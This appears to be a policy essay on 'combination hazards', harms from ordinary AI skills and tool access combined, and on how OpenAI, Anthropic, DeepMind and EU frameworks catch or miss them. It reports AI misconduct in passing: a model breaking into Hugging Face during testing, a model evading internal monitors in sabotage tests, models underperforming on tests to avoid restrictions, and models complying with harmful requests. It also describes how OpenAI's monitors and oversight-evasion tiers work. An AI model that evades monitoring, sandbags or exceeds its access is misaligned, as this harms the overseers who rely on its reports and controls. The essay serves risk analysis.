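Two studies from 2026 measured how people judge the messages used in the impersonation fraud, but did not measure the fraud directly. Doing so would mean having an agent run the whole operation on consenting participants and comparing its takings with those of human operators and of generic bulk messages.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) recruited 70 people online without telling them that the study concerned AI-written phishing. One group rated harmless emails and real spear-phishing emails, which are aimed at a particular person, and found the spear-phishing emails more suspicious by an average of 1.61 points. Another group rated spear-phishing emails written by a language model and found them 0.36 points *less* suspicious than harmless emails.

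The difference between the groups was far too large to be due to chance, but the real phishing emails may have been an easy baseline to beat. They came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing attacks. Emails get into such collections when somebody recognises them as phishing, so the most convincing ones may be missing. Participants also only rated the emails, and someone who finds an email plausible may still not send money.

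In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants judged AI-written messages containing four increasing levels of detail about the recipient's workplace. This resembles a removal test for one component of the fraud, because it varies the results of target research while the model writes every message. But the participants knew that the messages were simulated phishing and only said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The authors say that these answers do not estimate how often real phishing would succeed.

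Neither study included the sustained conversation, the planning or the payment. The studies support the claim that one or two components of the fraud are good enough, but they don't show how well the whole operation would work.

### How often do safe add-ons make a risky pair?

The example of a file reader and a network helper in one coding assistant comes from *When Safe Skills Collide*, published in June 2026. The paper also presents SkillReact, a system for estimating how common such pairs are. The add-ons, which the paper calls "skills", are packages of instructions and code that users install, not abilities of a model. What an add-on contributes, such as permission to read files, is closer to an affordance than to a capability.

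The researchers took add-ons from ClawHub, a public registry, and used a scanner to label each with up to eight functions, including reading files, handling passwords and sending data over the network. They defined ten forbidden patterns. For example, reading files and sending data together match the pattern for data theft. An add-on passed individual inspection if it matched none of these patterns, and a pair was flagged if its combined functions matched at least one.

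| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Add-ons analysed | 1,520 |
| Add-ons that passed individual inspection | 651 |
| Possible pairs of those add-ons | 211,575 |
| Pairs flagged by the scanner | 47,075 (22.25%) |
| Pattern matches in the flagged pairs | 78,878 |
| Matches estimated to be real risks | about 14,356 (18.2%) |

The researchers present the 22.25% only as an upper limit on what their scanner could find. The actual chance that two harmless add-ons are dangerous together is lower, for several reasons.

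One limitation is that the scanner searches for particular words and code without interpreting their meaning, so the phrase "no API keys needed" in a description can count as evidence that an add-on handles keys. When the researchers had Claude label the functions of 50 add-ons, its labels agreed with the scanner's only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

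A few hundred ordinary add-ons can produce a large number of flagged pairs. About 210 that send data and 160 that read files would produce some 33,600 pairs, close to the 33,708 that matched the data-theft pattern. Without the scanner's label for sending data, the flagged share would fall by 92%. The study counted every possible pair and had no data on which add-ons people install together.

To estimate how many matches were real, the researchers sampled 200 of them, 20 for each pattern. Two AI models assessed each match, then a person reviewed it and made the final decision. The reviewer upheld 39. Weighting the results by how common each pattern was gives the 18.2% in the table (95% confidence interval: 11.3% to 27.4%).

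That estimate depends heavily on a few cases. The data-theft pattern accounts for 43% of all matches, and the reviewer upheld two of the 20 reviewed. Upholding one more or one fewer would have changed the overall estimate by about two percentage points. The only reviewer saw the two AI models' verdicts before deciding, and agreed with all 159 on which the models agreed. The models may have been right every time, but a reviewer who had not seen their verdicts would have been a better check.

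The 18.2% also applies to pattern matches rather than pairs, and one pair can have several matches. If the matches in each pair are either all real or all false, about 4% of all pairs are actually risky. Without that assumption, the same estimate allows for up to 6.8%. Both figures are far below 22.25%, but 4% of the possible pairs in this sample would still be more than 8,000 pairs that inspecting add-ons individually could never catch.

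### Do agents act on the combination?

A risky pair does harm only if the agent uses it. The researchers gave six models the same openly harmful request and varied which add-ons appeared in their instructions. The risky pair did not make the models more willing to help. They complied in 17 of 18 trials with no add-ons, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair, which matched the relevant forbidden pattern.

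This result is weaker evidence against combination hazards than it first appears. The six models could only reply in text and had no working tools, so the add-ons could not give them any new ability to act. The trial measured willingness to comply, but the pairs matter because of what they enable a model to do. The request was also explicit, so the trial did not test cases where an agent causes harm during a task that nobody intended to be harmful.

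*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* tested working combinations of add-ons in a simulated environment. In one set of scenarios, harm occurred in 33.6% of trials when the agent had both add-ons, and in almost none when it had only one.

### Which cases pass the three tests?

Of the cases above, only the remote-worker fraud and the add-on pairs that survived review plausibly pass all three tests for a combination hazard.

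| Case | Every component below its threshold | Removing one component sharply reduces the harm | No threshold covers the combined ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Unknown | Yes for hacking, doubtful for writing | No |
| Remote-worker fraud | Very likely | Probably | Yes |
| Espionage | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Attacks described by the NCSC | Unknown | Probably | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Unknown | Unknown | No |
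| Add-on pairs upheld on review | Yes | Yes, by the study's definition | Yes |

The four hacking cases fail the coverage test under any framework that tracks hacking as a whole operation. The extortion campaign involves some skills that no hacking test would measure, such as writing the ransom note, but a criminal with stolen files could write that without help.

The frameworks may still have failed in cases that don't pass the test. If the models in these cases were below their hacking thresholds, serious harm occurred in an area developers were watching, at a skill level they had judged acceptable. The remedy would be a lower threshold or better safeguards below it, rather than a search for unknown combinations.

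The remote-worker fraud qualifies because its components, such as routine web development and polite emails, are so ordinary that no capability threshold is likely to apply to them. METR's listed threat models also do not explicitly include employment fraud. The case is weakest on the removal test, which relies on Anthropic's judgement that the operators could neither program nor write professional English without Claude, because someone who could do both would need only the false identity.

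The add-on pairs pass most clearly, but the harm is much smaller. The frameworks set no thresholds for reading a file or sending a message, neither ability alone is enough to steal data, and the frameworks are not designed to prevent the loss of one user's files. The harm would be severe only if the same pair ran on very many computers, or on one holding something very valuable.

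## Which combinations do developers' frameworks catch, and which do they miss?

Frameworks catch many combinations within the areas they track, because several thresholds describe a whole operation, such as a cyberattack from start to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic also name some combinations of general skills, mainly ones that could help a model escape human control. Both leave out everyday skills that can be combined to commit ordinary crimes such as fraud, mainly because the harm is too small or too widely spread to count as severe.

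### OpenAI's two frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains the company's own rules for the most severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote when announcing the newer framework that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach.

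OpenAI is now revising that foundation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company said it needed a broader approach than its current framework. Constantin called this a rewrite, while OpenAI used the word "evolve".

The April 2025 categories were still in use two weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer training practices as work in progress. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the *Preparedness Framework* by early December, so the second is the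 one to examine.

### Five criteria and the "capability area"

OpenAI starts from the belief that only a limited number of capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. It makes a capability a tracked category if the risk meets five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's scenario-based framework:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm in the capability area, and frontier AI enables it.
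- Measurable: tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model within the capability area leads to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools like those of 2021. The comparison includes the scale, the type of attacker and the cost.
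- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

The first and third criteria both refer to "the capability area" in the singular. Suppose an assessor goes through the impersonation fraud one area at a time. Under persuasion, the assessor finds convincing messages but no means of choosing victims or collecting money. Under coding, the assessor finds some simple scripts, and under planning, competent organisation. No single area contains a complete path to the victim's savings, so none meets the first criterion, even though the areas combined do contain such a path. In Spera's terms, the assessor has computed the closure of each capability but not of the whole set.

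The wording makes this mistake easy but not inevitable, because OpenAI can define an area as broadly as it likes. Cybersecurity already combines several skills, and an assessor who had considered each one separately might also have found no path to a major cyberattack. But hacking was a recognised profession and crime long before language models, so people already knew that these skills belong together. OpenAI could define automated fraud as an area in the same way. The criteria are therefore most likely to exclude combinations that nobody has yet named.

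### The fraud against the criteria

Automated fraud would meet the first criterion if OpenAI treated it as a single area, and it could probably meet the second. A persuasion score would be a poor measure, because the damage also depends on the cost of each attempt and the accounts the agent can use. A test of the whole operation would measure the harm better.

The fraud may also count as net new, even though impersonation is an old crime, because OpenAI's comparison includes scale, attacker and cost. It could qualify if an agent makes each attempt much cheaper or lets three people run an operation that used to need hundreds.

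The severity thresholds exclude it. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each success brings in $2,000 and each attempt costs 50 cents. "Hundreds of billions" is taken as $200 billion. The second column uses the lower threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident.

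| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss required | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Successful frauds | 100 million | 500,000 |
| Attempts | 100 billion | 500 million |
| Cost of the attempts | $50 billion | $250 million |

To reach the higher threshold, criminals would have to make about twelve attempts for every person alive. OpenAI's definition does not require the damage to come from one gang or one incident, so an assessor could add up the losses from every group that used such agents. Even across all those groups, 100 million successful frauds is implausible.

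A very large operation could reach the lower threshold, but only if the assessor counts the whole campaign as a single incident. If each deception counts as its own incident, the loss per incident is $2,000, and the campaign stays below the threshold however many victims it has. The same problem would arise with the North Korean remote-worker scheme, which collects its money from many employers.

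The fraud would probably fail the fifth criterion too. One victim may never recover the money, but the harm is severe only in total, and that total builds up over months while banks learn to recognise the pattern and block payments. Few crimes made up of many small thefts could meet this criterion, however large the sum. Rewording "capability area" would therefore not bring the fraud into the framework. The wording matters more for a combination that could kill thousands of people and has no familiar name.

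OpenAI deliberately set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and it handles lesser harms elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra acts more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when someone asks it to carry out tasks that involve fraud. This finding concerns harmful requests, so it gives little evidence of how Astra would act if a gang gave it one innocent-looking task at a time.

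Some of OpenAI's other tests do cover harm spread over several messages. The system card describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on these tests. A safeguard called "safety context" also combines warning signs from different conversations. The same approach might help with fraud, but a gang could divide its work among many accounts so that no single account's history contains the whole operation.

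### Thresholds that describe whole operations

Within the three tracked categories, OpenAI often sets thresholds for an assembled system. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical in biology and chemistry if people can connect it to laboratory tools and it then completes the full process of making a biological threat without human help. That threshold includes an affordance, the laboratory equipment, as well as the model's knowledge.

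One definition of Critical for AI self-improvement depends only on results, whatever mixture of coding, planning and research skill produces them. A model qualifies if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

But a threshold that describes a whole operation may depend on tests of its parts. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it gave Astra four tests of that skill. Because the model refused some questions, the system card reports two scores for each test, including an adjusted score that counts refusals as successes.

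| Test | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (60 questions) | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on two of the four tests before adjustment and on three after. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High. It also draws on expert attempts to misuse the model, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies.

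Testing the main obstacle is reasonable if OpenAI has identified it correctly. The test is a removal test in reverse. If novices fail only because they lack laboratory skill, a model that supplies the skill completes the combination. If something else also stops them, such as obtaining materials, a high score overstates the danger. If novices could hire someone with the skill, a low score would understate what an agent good at planning and purchasing could add. OpenAI's framework mentions testing whether a model can order materials online, so the company has considered at least one other part of the chain.

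OpenAI's framework also tries to allow for scaffolds by calling for tests with the best ones available and treating the results as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. It covers new agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and significant new features for existing models if these might take a deployment over a threshold, so giving an old model new tools can prompt a new assessment. But that assessment still concerns biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, so an assessor could follow the framework exactly and have no reason to ask about fraud.

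### General skills that matter alongside a tracked one

OpenAI also studies five "research categories" that do not meet its criteria for tracking. Three concern general skills or combinations of skills: long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication and adaptation. The other two are sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and nuclear and radiological threats.

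Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for one of the severe harms OpenAI already tracks. The definition includes deceiving people where the operation requires it, so it combines planning, action and persuasion. If a model has this ability and is High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model acts against its developer's intentions. A model below High in every tracked category doesn't trigger this requirement, so the rule adds no safeguards for it, however well it combines ordinary skills.

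OpenAI singles out the combination of hacking skill and long-range autonomy. In the entry for High cybersecurity capability, it warns that a model with both might get around the sandboxes that isolate it and the systems that monitor it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to manage every other risk.

Fifteen months after that warning, in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's ability. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, in which advanced models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks, and had not monitored every training run and test that used tools. OpenAI had thus identified the dangerous combination in advance and used it to decide what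 to monitor, but it missed this case because the decision depended on an estimate of the model's ability that was too low.

In OpenAI's framework, autonomous replication and adaptation comes closest to a combination hazard. A model with this ability could survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. OpenAI specifies that the model would do all this without using capabilities from the tracked categories. OpenAI therefore recognises in principle that skills its framework does not track could cause severe harm.

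Recognition has had limited practical effect so far. The first version of the framework tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single category. In the second version, OpenAI split it into three and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category, saying the threat models for the other two were not mature enough. For autonomous replication, the response listed in the second version is to convert it to a tracked category. Dividing a broad category can make testing more precise, since each part gets its own evaluations, but here it left two of the three parts without thresholds.

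The fraud agent would not qualify anyway, because it does not need to copy itself or resist shutdown while a gang pays for its computing and wants it to keep running.

### Persuasion judged by itself

The first version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI removed in April 2025 without making it a research category. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not meet its definition of severe harm. It still studies how persuasive its models are, forbids their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations.

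*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a wider response but argues that OpenAI should still track the risk. The critic also put OpenAI's argument to the company's own o3 model, whose response called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to make persuasion at least a research category. A model's response is weak evidence about policy, but the critic's main point does not depend on it, since a risk that society must help to manage may still be worth measuring before release.

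OpenAI's removal of persuasion also shows how a capability can drop out of a framework when a developer assesses it alone. Persuasion by itself may never cause thousands of deaths, but some operations that could do so may be impossible without it. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy reflects this by including deception of people as a possible step in a cyberattack, but the framework sets no level of persuasive skill at which a model would require stronger safeguards.

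### A lower bar and joint tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly brings back persuasion. It lists four categories of risk: offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For hacking and weapons, the top two of its three tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion or democratic processes, although its definition, the "strategic distortion of human behavior", seems broad enough to include tricking someone into sending money. The company calls its approach exploratory and has set no graded tiers for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument is somewhat persuasive for fraud, because the accounts, the victims and the number of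 attempts become visible only when someone uses the system. But relying on monitoring also means that a model's persuasive ability will not delay its release under this framework.

Loss of control is the more interesting category for combinations. OpenAI's three tiers take account of how independently a model works, how well it deceives and whether it might take unauthorised action:

| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to deceive or evade oversight |
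|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow situations when strongly prompted |
| 2 | Broadly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

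These tiers measure skills jointly, whereas the tracked categories do so for autonomy and deception only through side conditions. But OpenAI defines each tier as though the two columns rise together. A model might surpass the best experts at work and still be poor at hiding what it does, or it might be mediocre at work but very good at deception. Neither profile fits a single row, so OpenAI would have to decide which column counts. Combination hazards can easily involve such uneven profiles, because the harm may require a high level of one skill and only a little of another. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except for the risks of self-improvement, so it may yet resolve the problem.

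Part of OpenAI's definition of loss of control could cover the fraud, because it includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Some legal systems treat obtaining money by deception as theft, and an agent that handles every case without supervision could count as autonomous. But the agent is doing exactly what the gang wants, so arguably nobody has lost control. Even if the definition does cover the fraud, the skills the fraud requires fit the lowest tier, because an agent can deceive a worried relative without being able to hide anything from OpenAI's monitors.

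### Safeguards that depend on tools

OpenAI has yet to revise its thresholds, but it has changed what triggers some of its safeguards. Since the Hugging Face breach, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The rule combines general ability with an affordance, in this case tools. It applies whether or not the model has crossed a threshold in a tracked category, so it could catch a dangerous combination that nobody had predicted.

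The monitoring starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the whole sequence of actions and the model's available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the responsible staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

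An investigator who looks at the whole sequence can recognise a theft even when its separate steps, such as reading a file and opening a network connection, look harmless. This method depends on the model leaving evidence. According to the system card, Astra sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers instructed it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra is generally more inclined than Sol to break safety rules, and rated Astra better aligned overall.

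OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to all of Astra's tool use by outside customers. For these customers, the system looks for misalignment, so it may miss an agent that commits fraud on its owner's instructions. OpenAI's separate safeguards against misuse would have to catch that fraud.

The planned revision of the *Preparedness Framework* may extend this approach. OpenAI says the revised version should take fuller account of what future models can do and of the settings where they run. A threshold that accounted for the environment could directly describe combinations of skills and affordances.

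### Anthropic's threshold for sabotage

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has a threshold of this kind. One of the capability or usage thresholds in version 3.4, in effect since July, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A system meets the threshold if these features together make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

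Each ingredient is common in some form. Companies rely heavily on much of their software, administrators' tools have access to sensitive assets, and many agents work independently for hours. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside large AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. The model would not need exceptional skill, because much of its power would come from the position the company had given it.

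To address this combination, Anthropic recommends that developers divide up internal systems and restrict access to them, review the model's code, monitor its behaviour, and gather evidence about whether it tends to deceive. Dividing up systems and restricting access removes an affordance without changing the model's skills. A developer that used only capability thresholds might conclude that a moderately skilled model needed no special treatment.

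Several of Anthropic's other thresholds describe results that require many skills. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. This is close to looking for the last step that still needs a person. For automated research, one test is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, so the threshold includes price as well as research skill.

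Anthropic used to rely more on fixed capability levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy set required safeguards for each level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic has instead asked developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Such an argument can deal with an unforeseen mixture of skills and access that no fixed level describes, but its quality is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment.

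The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations if other developers don't. For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic plans to publish Risk Reports describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommended standard but does not guarantee it, partly because future models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

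Anthropic's Risk Reports can cover a danger that belongs to no single capability, because they must explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together and assess the total risk. Anthropic also aims to have credible outside reviewers examine the reports. But an assessor still has to think of the danger, and the policy concerns only catastrophes on the scale of existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Fraud against half a million families would fall far below that scale. Anthropic leaves lesser harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and deals with the numerical definitions in California's law in separate documents.

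### Google DeepMind and the European Code of Practice

Google DeepMind's method, as METR quoted it in December 2025, is the closest of the developers' methods to a search for minimal unsafe sets, because it is meant to identify the smallest set of capabilities that each path to severe harm requires. That set can have more than one member. For the fraud, it would be all five of the agent's skills.

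The method can catch a combination only if the path to harm is foreseeable and the harm is severe. Because DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, its assessors had more reason than OpenAI's to examine persuasive skill before release, but the fraud may require only competent messages.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists propensities (how a model tends to behave) and affordances as sources of risk, as well as capabilities. An assessor using this list for the fraud would at least consider the agent's access to accounts, along with its five skills and its willingness to deceive strangers. The list does not guarantee that the assessor will consider them in combination.

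The Code's influence on thresholds is harder to see. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the Code, but it defines the tiers mostly by what a model can do. The top tiers for hacking and weapons mention tools or equipment, while the loss-of-control tiers don't specify a level of access. Two agents built on the same model would therefore fall into the same loss-of-control tier, even if they could reach different accounts.

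## Does severe harm always pass through a capability that is already tracked?

Frameworks leave out most of the everyday skills behind the impersonation fraud, but this matters little if severe harm always requires something else that a framework does track. The argument that it does is that catastrophes are hard to cause, so each must require at least one ability that very few people or systems have. On this view, planning, polite emails and simple code may contribute to a catastrophe but cannot cause one without a scarce ability. A developer could then test only for the scarce abilities, provided they are few and experts know what they are.

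OpenAI's belief that only a "limited number" of capabilities matter for severe harm is part of this argument. In Spera's terms, the list of tracked capabilities has to include at least one member, though not every member, of each minimal unsafe set that leads to severe harm. If a hundred combinations could produce a biological weapon and every one requires laboratory skill, a test of laboratory skill covers them all. But the argument fails if even one route to severe harm avoids everything on the list.

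### How long would the list have to be?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated that if companies and governments carried on as before, 18 of the 24 would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years.

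The eighteen risks can't be compared directly with OpenAI's three tracked categories, which are capabilities. Several risks could depend on one capability, and some depend on none in particular. For example, "Competitive dynamics", one of the highest rated, concerns companies and states that rush out unsafe systems. The figures are also averages of opinion, and small changes in the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

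The survey's definition of "dangerous capabilities", a risk to which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, is a bigger problem for the argument. It names eight abilities: deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, hacking, AI development, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and self-proliferation. OpenAI's tracked categories correspond to three of them. The list is short, so the scarce abilities may well be few, but it is harder to argue that developers already track them.

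### Biological and nuclear weapons

The argument is strongest for biological weapons, where knowledge alone has not been enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

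So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Still, about 94% of all participants failed, even though the researchers supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

Knowledge seems to be spreading faster than practical skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

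Biosecurity researchers dispute how much protection the practical barrier gives. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so inexperience was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial may understate what a novice could do today. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The five people who finished using only the internet are weak evidence for this view.

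The scarce-ability argument can hold whether the real obstacle is expert knowledge or laboratory work, because OpenAI's biological category covers both. Tests in that category might therefore detect a model that removes either obstacle.

The scarce things needed to build a nuclear weapon mostly have to come from outside the model. OpenAI points to classified expertise, specialised equipment and fissile material. No model can generate enriched uranium, so controls on the material protect against every combination of capabilities that needs it, including ones that no AI developer has thought of.

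### Cyberattack

OpenAI rates new kinds of cyberattack as the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Its Critical threshold, which Astra has crossed, mostly describes the ability to create them. If every severe cyberattack needed something new, the argument would work well for cyberattacks.

Attackers can often use scale instead of discovering new weaknesses. If 1% of 5,000 organisations have left a well-known weakness open, an agent that checks all of them will find about 50 it can break into. This works because the attacker will accept any victim. An attacker who wants to break into one particular organisation may need a new method if that organisation has already fixed the weakness.

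An extortion gang can therefore substitute many ordinary attacks for a novel one more easily than a state that wants to disable a particular power grid can. Whether the 50 break-ins amount to severe harm depends on who the victims are. Dental practices would recover, but attacks on 50 hospitals in the same week, or on one supplier whose software all of them run, might bring the total harm much closer to OpenAI's lower threshold.

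The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that AI had mainly accelerated or scaled up existing methods of attack. The experts could not tell how much AI had increased the number of attacks, since better detection could also explain the rise. The British cases from the autumn fit the same pattern.

OpenAI's High threshold partly addresses this objection, because a model can reach it by removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks. But the threshold's examples are complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. An agent that tries to exploit old weaknesses in badly defended organisations might do neither. Even if OpenAI read the threshold broadly enough to include such an agent, its safeguards would not affect a gang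 that uses another developer's open model.

### Loss of control

Nobody has established which ability is the scarce one for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about whether this could happen at all, and about "exactly what combination or level of capabilities would be required".

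The report lists seven relevant capabilities without claiming that the list is complete:

- acting on plans independently, with tools and despite obstacles;
- deception;
- inferring what people believe and want;
- situational awareness;
- evading oversight;
- persuasion;
- copying itself and adapting to new circumstances.

A system would have to combine several of these capabilities over long periods and in real environments. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not do this.

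The skill an AI system needs to evade oversight depends on how good the oversight is, so no fixed level of that skill can serve as a safe limit. This weakens one possible defense of the argument, which is that evading oversight is the scarce ability because a system that people can observe and stop is still under control. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, it did not need to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because OpenAI was not monitoring it. That incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control.

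Capabilities are also only one of three factors in the report's account. The system must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI can reach and has permission to do. A moderately skilled model that administers a cloud computing platform may be more dangerous than a more capable one that answers customers' questions. Anthropic's sabotage threshold reflects the role of opportunity, which a list of scarce abilities would leave out.

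Testing is also less dependable for deception. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model that is good at deception may be able to fake a poor result. The argument assumes that developers can measure the scarce ability, but deception is one of the few abilities that a model could use to distort the measurement.

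### Harm that accumulates

The argument also assumes that a catastrophe is a single event. Ord has defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many smaller disruptions, such as scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, gradually weaken institutions and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

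The disruptions Kasirzadeh describes make later ones worse, whereas the losses of fraud victims only add up. Suppose a society has 100 units of resilience, and each month AI-related disruptions remove three while repairs restore two. After five years it has 40 units left, and it collapses under a shock that takes 50 to absorb, which it could have survived at the start. No AI system gains a new ability in the month of the collapse, so a test for scarce abilities would give no warning.

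If repairs restored three units a month, nothing would accumulate. So the disagreement is largely about whether banks, courts, newspapers and software companies can repair damage as fast as AI helps to cause it. Kasirzadeh offers a systems analysis rather than measurements, and leaves finding the critical thresholds to other work. Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group included Kasirzadeh, discuss a related possibility, that damage to people's ability to make their own decisions could spread through economic and political systems. They call it "highly speculative" and note that methods for detecting such effects are lacking.

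The accumulative view is a coherent objection to the scarce-ability argument, but there is too little evidence to show that an accumulative catastrophe is likely. Even if one is likely, a developer's framework may be the wrong place to look for it, because each company sees only what its own models contribute, and every company's contribution could be small.

### Would a longer list help?

Defenders of short lists of tracked capabilities can accept that ordinary skills cause harm. They argue that usage policies, account bans and the police should handle lesser harms, and that a longer list would draw attention away from the gravest risks, which is roughly OpenAI's reason for its high bar.

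Twenty general skills can form 190 pairs and 38,760 sets of six, and almost all of these would be harmless. A safety team that tried to examine them all would have little time left for biological weapons. Limited time is a good reason not to test every combination, but a weaker reason not to track a few complete operations. Adding automated fraud, for example, would mean one more threat model on the list.

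Saeri and colleagues' survey partly supports the defenders. When the experts assumed that society would adopt pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. But three of those five were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power, none of which depends on a single ability that a developer could test.

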